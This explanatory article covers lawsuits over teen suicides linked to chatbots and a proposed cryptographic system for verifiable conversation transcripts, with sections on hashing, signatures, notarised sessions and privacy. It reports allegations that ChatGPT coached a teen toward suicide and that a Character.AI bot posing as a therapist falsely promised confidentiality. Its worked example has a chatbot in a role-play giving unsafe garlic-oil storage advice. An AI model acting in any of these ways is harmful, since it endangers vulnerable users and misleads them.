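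*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a California high school student who died at 16. His family says that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself, and their complaint quotes his chats. OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT didn't cause his death, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context".

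OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could read what each side quoted but not the full conversations. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, which suggests that the family wasn't worried about the missing context.

The figure of 100 referrals is a reasonable answer to a claim that ChatGPT always ignored signs of danger, but it doesn't answer a complaint about a particular message. It is also hard to interpret without the total number of replies about suicide, since 100 referrals would be half of 200 replies but one in 20 of 2,000. The order matters too, because early referrals wouldn't excuse later encouragement.

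Families' counts can also lack the context needed to interpret them. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A reader would want to know how many other sessions there were and whether the son or ChatGPT introduced the words.

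In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the dispute was about access. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that she hadn't been allowed to see her son's "last final words" because the company claimed that the chats were "confidential trade secrets", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Her lawyers had privileged access to all the logs, as Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reported, so they could check a quotation against the rest of the record even though she couldn't.

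Garcia's case is effectively over. She, Character.AI and Google told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. *Raine* doesn't appear to have gone to trial. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 similar suits so that one court could handle their shared legal issues and exchange of evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Another judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

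Xing and colleagues cite both cases as reasons to have conversation records that anyone can verify. They write that the plaintiffs submitted complete records, which conflicts with OpenAI's account of *Raine*. Their proposal mainly addresses tampering, while the public arguments in these cases have been about context and access. The proposal could still have helped Garcia's lawyers check whether the company had given them everything.

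### Hashes, chains and signatures

The proposed system, Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The VCT prototype uses a standard method called SHA-256, which gives 64 characters however long the text is. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

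VCT treats each prompt and its answer as one turn, and calculates a hash for the turn that also depends on the turn before:

$$h_k = \text{Hash}(h_{k-1} \,\|\, Q_k \,\|\, A_k \,\|\, M_k \,\|\, F_k \,\|\, t_k)$$

Here $Q_k$ is the prompt in turn $k$, $A_k$ is the answer, $M_k$ is the model's name and settings, $F_k$ describes any uploaded files, and $t_k$ is the time. The symbol $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. The first turn has no predecessor, so VCT uses a string of zeros for $h_0$.

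Suppose a conversation has four turns. The user asks for a recipe for garlic in oil, then tells the chatbot to play a careless cook who gives bad advice. Next, the user asks how long the jar will keep at room temperature, and the chatbot replies "months", although home-made garlic oil kept that way can cause botulism. Finally, the user asks for a label for the jar.

The table shows what happens to the hashes if the provider later changes "months" to "hours", or if the user removes the second turn to hide the provocation. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

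| Turn | Original | "Months" changed to "hours" | Second turn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recipe | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. "Play a careless cook" | a94f | a94f | |
| 3. How long it keeps | 03b8 | 5d70 | 68f2 |
| 4. Label | e25d | 91ac | c017 |

Either change alters every later hash, including the last one. A checker who knows that the last hash should be e25d can recalculate the chain and see that something is wrong.

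A forger can also recalculate the chain and present c017 as the correct ending. VCT prevents this with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code for a given text that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with the matching public key. The user's secret key comes from a password and a secret number stored on the user's devices, so the provider can't sign for the user.

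If the user and the provider signed each conversation separately, somebody could remove a whole conversation undetected. VCT therefore takes the last hash of each branch of a conversation (a branch is one path through the conversation, as explained below), hashes these in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. It then combines the hashes of all the conversations in the account in the same way. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The user and the provider both sign the account's root, with the time, after every turn.

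A checker can confirm that a conversation belongs to an account by using the hashes along the path from the conversation to the root, without reading the whole account. In the largest test, which began with 100 conversations, these hashes took up 256 bytes.

Cutting turns from the end of a conversation is harder to catch than altering the middle. Both parties also signed the record after the third turn, so someone could present only the first three turns with those earlier signatures, and the shortened record would pass verification. The other party would have to produce a later signature to show that turns were missing.

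### Regenerated answers and deleted conversations

Chat services usually let users regenerate an answer or edit an earlier prompt. In VCT, either action starts a new branch from the last unchanged turn, and the old branch stays in the record.

This would preserve the number of attempts, which screenshots usually leave out. If the user had regenerated the third answer 19 times before getting "months", the conversation would have 20 branches, and its root would depend on all of them. If the user had started a new conversation for each attempt, someone who could see the whole account could still find them, but using 20 different accounts would hide them.

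A conversation can also branch when a user continues it on two devices, such as a phone and a laptop. VCT keeps both branches, and the devices can compare their signed roots to check whether the provider has shown them different histories.

Users can delete a whole conversation but not a single turn. VCT replaces the conversation's root with

$$\text{Hash}(\text{"DEL\_SESSION"} \,\|\, \text{old root} \,\|\, \text{time of deletion})$$

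The provider then hides or erases the text as the law requires. The new hash shows that a conversation existed and when the user deleted it, but not what it contained. If anyone kept a copy, the old root could still prove that the copy was genuine.

### Signed excerpts can still mislead

People rarely want to publish their whole account, so VCT lets users share selected turns from a conversation. The provider's server first proves to the user's device that these turns belong to the signed account. It then links them into a new chain, and the user and the provider both sign the last hash. A recipient can check the signatures without contacting the provider, and can detect whether anyone has changed, reordered or removed any of the selected turns.

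However, the new chain isn't linked to the turns the user left out. The user in the garlic example could select turns 1, 3 and 4. The recipient would then see a normal conversation about a recipe that ends in dangerous advice, with two valid signatures. Xing and colleagues list selective disclosure by a malicious user among the threats they consider, but this part of their design doesn't prevent it. A signed excerpt might be more misleading than a screenshot, because people would be more inclined to trust it.

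As a simple improvement, the provider could sign a statement of what the excerpt contains, such as "turns 1, 3 and 4 of 4, from the last of 20 branches", so that recipients would know what to ask for. A stronger version would let recipients check the excerpt against the original chain. They would currently need the full text of every later turn to do this, because each hash is calculated directly from the text. If VCT hashed each turn's text first and built the chain from those hashes, the sharer could supply a hash in place of each withheld turn, and the recipient could see where the gaps were.

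VCT also leaves out hidden context. It records the model's name, the temperature and a number called a nonce, which Xing and colleagues list among the settings that make the output deterministic. If the nonce works as a seed, the record could help someone replay the answer. But it has no field for the system prompt, saved memory, custom instructions or search results. If the user had put the request to play a careless cook in the custom instructions, even the complete signed conversation would omit it.

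Providers could fix this without publishing their system prompts by adding a hash of everything the model received. A judge who later obtained the full text under seal could check it against the hash. The provider should also hash a random number together with the text, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short or predictable text and check the guess against the hash.

Even a complete record covers only what happened in one account, so it can't show how often the chatbot fails this way.

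### What signing costs

Xing and colleagues measured the overhead with a Python prototype, using artificial conversations and no real chatbot. In a test with 20 conversations of long text, hashes and signatures added about 21 kilobytes to 2.3 megabytes of storage, an increase of 0.9%.

The percentage of extra data depends heavily on the length of the text. Each turn adds roughly 200 bytes, which is 1% of a 20,000-character exchange but 10% of a 2,000-character one. With turns of about 41 bytes, the extra data took up three times as much space as the text. Even a billion turns would add only about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

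The delays were short too:

| Test | Adding a turn | Merging changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
| Almost empty account, short text | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms |
| 100 conversations, short text | About 7 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, long text | About 9 ms | 58.3 ms |

People usually wait seconds for a chatbot's answer, so they wouldn't notice any of these delays. But the measurements exclude network time, and VCT needs the user's device to send back a signature after each turn. The measurements also don't cover the work of running the system for hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will lose their keys.

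### Notarised web sessions

VCT can't work unless the provider signs, and no major chatbot company seems to offer anything like it. According to Xing and colleagues, existing platforms have no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context and when. Users can create shared links or download their chats, but anyone can edit a downloaded file.

A user who doesn't want to depend on the provider can bring in a third party. An ordinary web connection leaves no proof for outsiders. TLS, the encryption websites use, lets the browser check that a page came from the provider. But the browser and the provider protect the page with keys they both hold, so the user could have made up the contents of a saved session afterwards.

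TLSNotary, an open-source project, solves this by splitting the user's half of the connection between the user's computer and a second computer, the notary. Neither has the complete keys during the session, so the user can't invent a reply from the provider. The notary signs a hash-like commitment to the data without seeing the conversation, and the user can later reveal all or part of the data. To the provider, the user looks like an ordinary visitor. Other systems route the encrypted connection through a witness's server, which records traffic it can't read, and the user later proves what the traffic contained.

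Someone could use this method after a bad answer appears, by reopening the conversation and notarising the page. That could help an employee whose organisation has turned off public links. The method works only while the provider still displays the conversation, and it proves what the provider's server sent during the notarised visit. If the provider had already altered the answer, the notary would certify the altered version.

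The notary has to be independent, because a user who also controlled the notary's computer could forge any record. Notarising also takes extra computing and data traffic, and it does not stop a user from running many sessions and notarising only the worst. VCT's account record protects better against this selection, at least for a checker who can see all of it.

### The privacy cost of complete records

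Complete records are useful in a dispute because they contain everything, but that also makes them dangerous to keep. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." When the company went bankrupt, it offered users' private conversations for sale or licence along with its other assets. According to the headline of EPIC's *AI Weekly*, this affected 20 million users.

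State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that it had to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing the sale, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to the court's approval. It said that user data would go to the buyer, except for data from users under 18.

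Other people can read a company's logs even if the company hasn't failed. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. In the copyright suits, a court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

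Signatures would increase the risk to users, because a signed record can also be used against the person who signed it. Xing and colleagues mention a criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. A defendant can now argue that somebody else used the account or that the log is wrong. Either argument would be much harder to make if the conversation had been signed with a key from the defendant's own phone. A signature would also make it much harder for users to deny an embarrassing conversation that leaked.

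VCT stores the full text on the provider's servers, while the user's devices need to keep only the latest signed root and some keys. A provider that wanted to protect privacy could instead leave the text with the user and keep only the hashes. A sale or leak of the provider's data would then reveal very little, but the provider couldn't supply missing context if a user quoted selectively. OpenAI could answer the Raine family's excerpts with others only because it still had the chats. A family might also lose the only copy if the phone holding it broke.

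As a compromise, the provider could store the text for a fixed period, then erase it unless the user, a bereaved family or a court asks to have it kept. VCT allows this because the hashes remain valid after the text is erased. Users who expected a dispute could save their own copy before the deadline, and anyone could still check that copy against the signed root.
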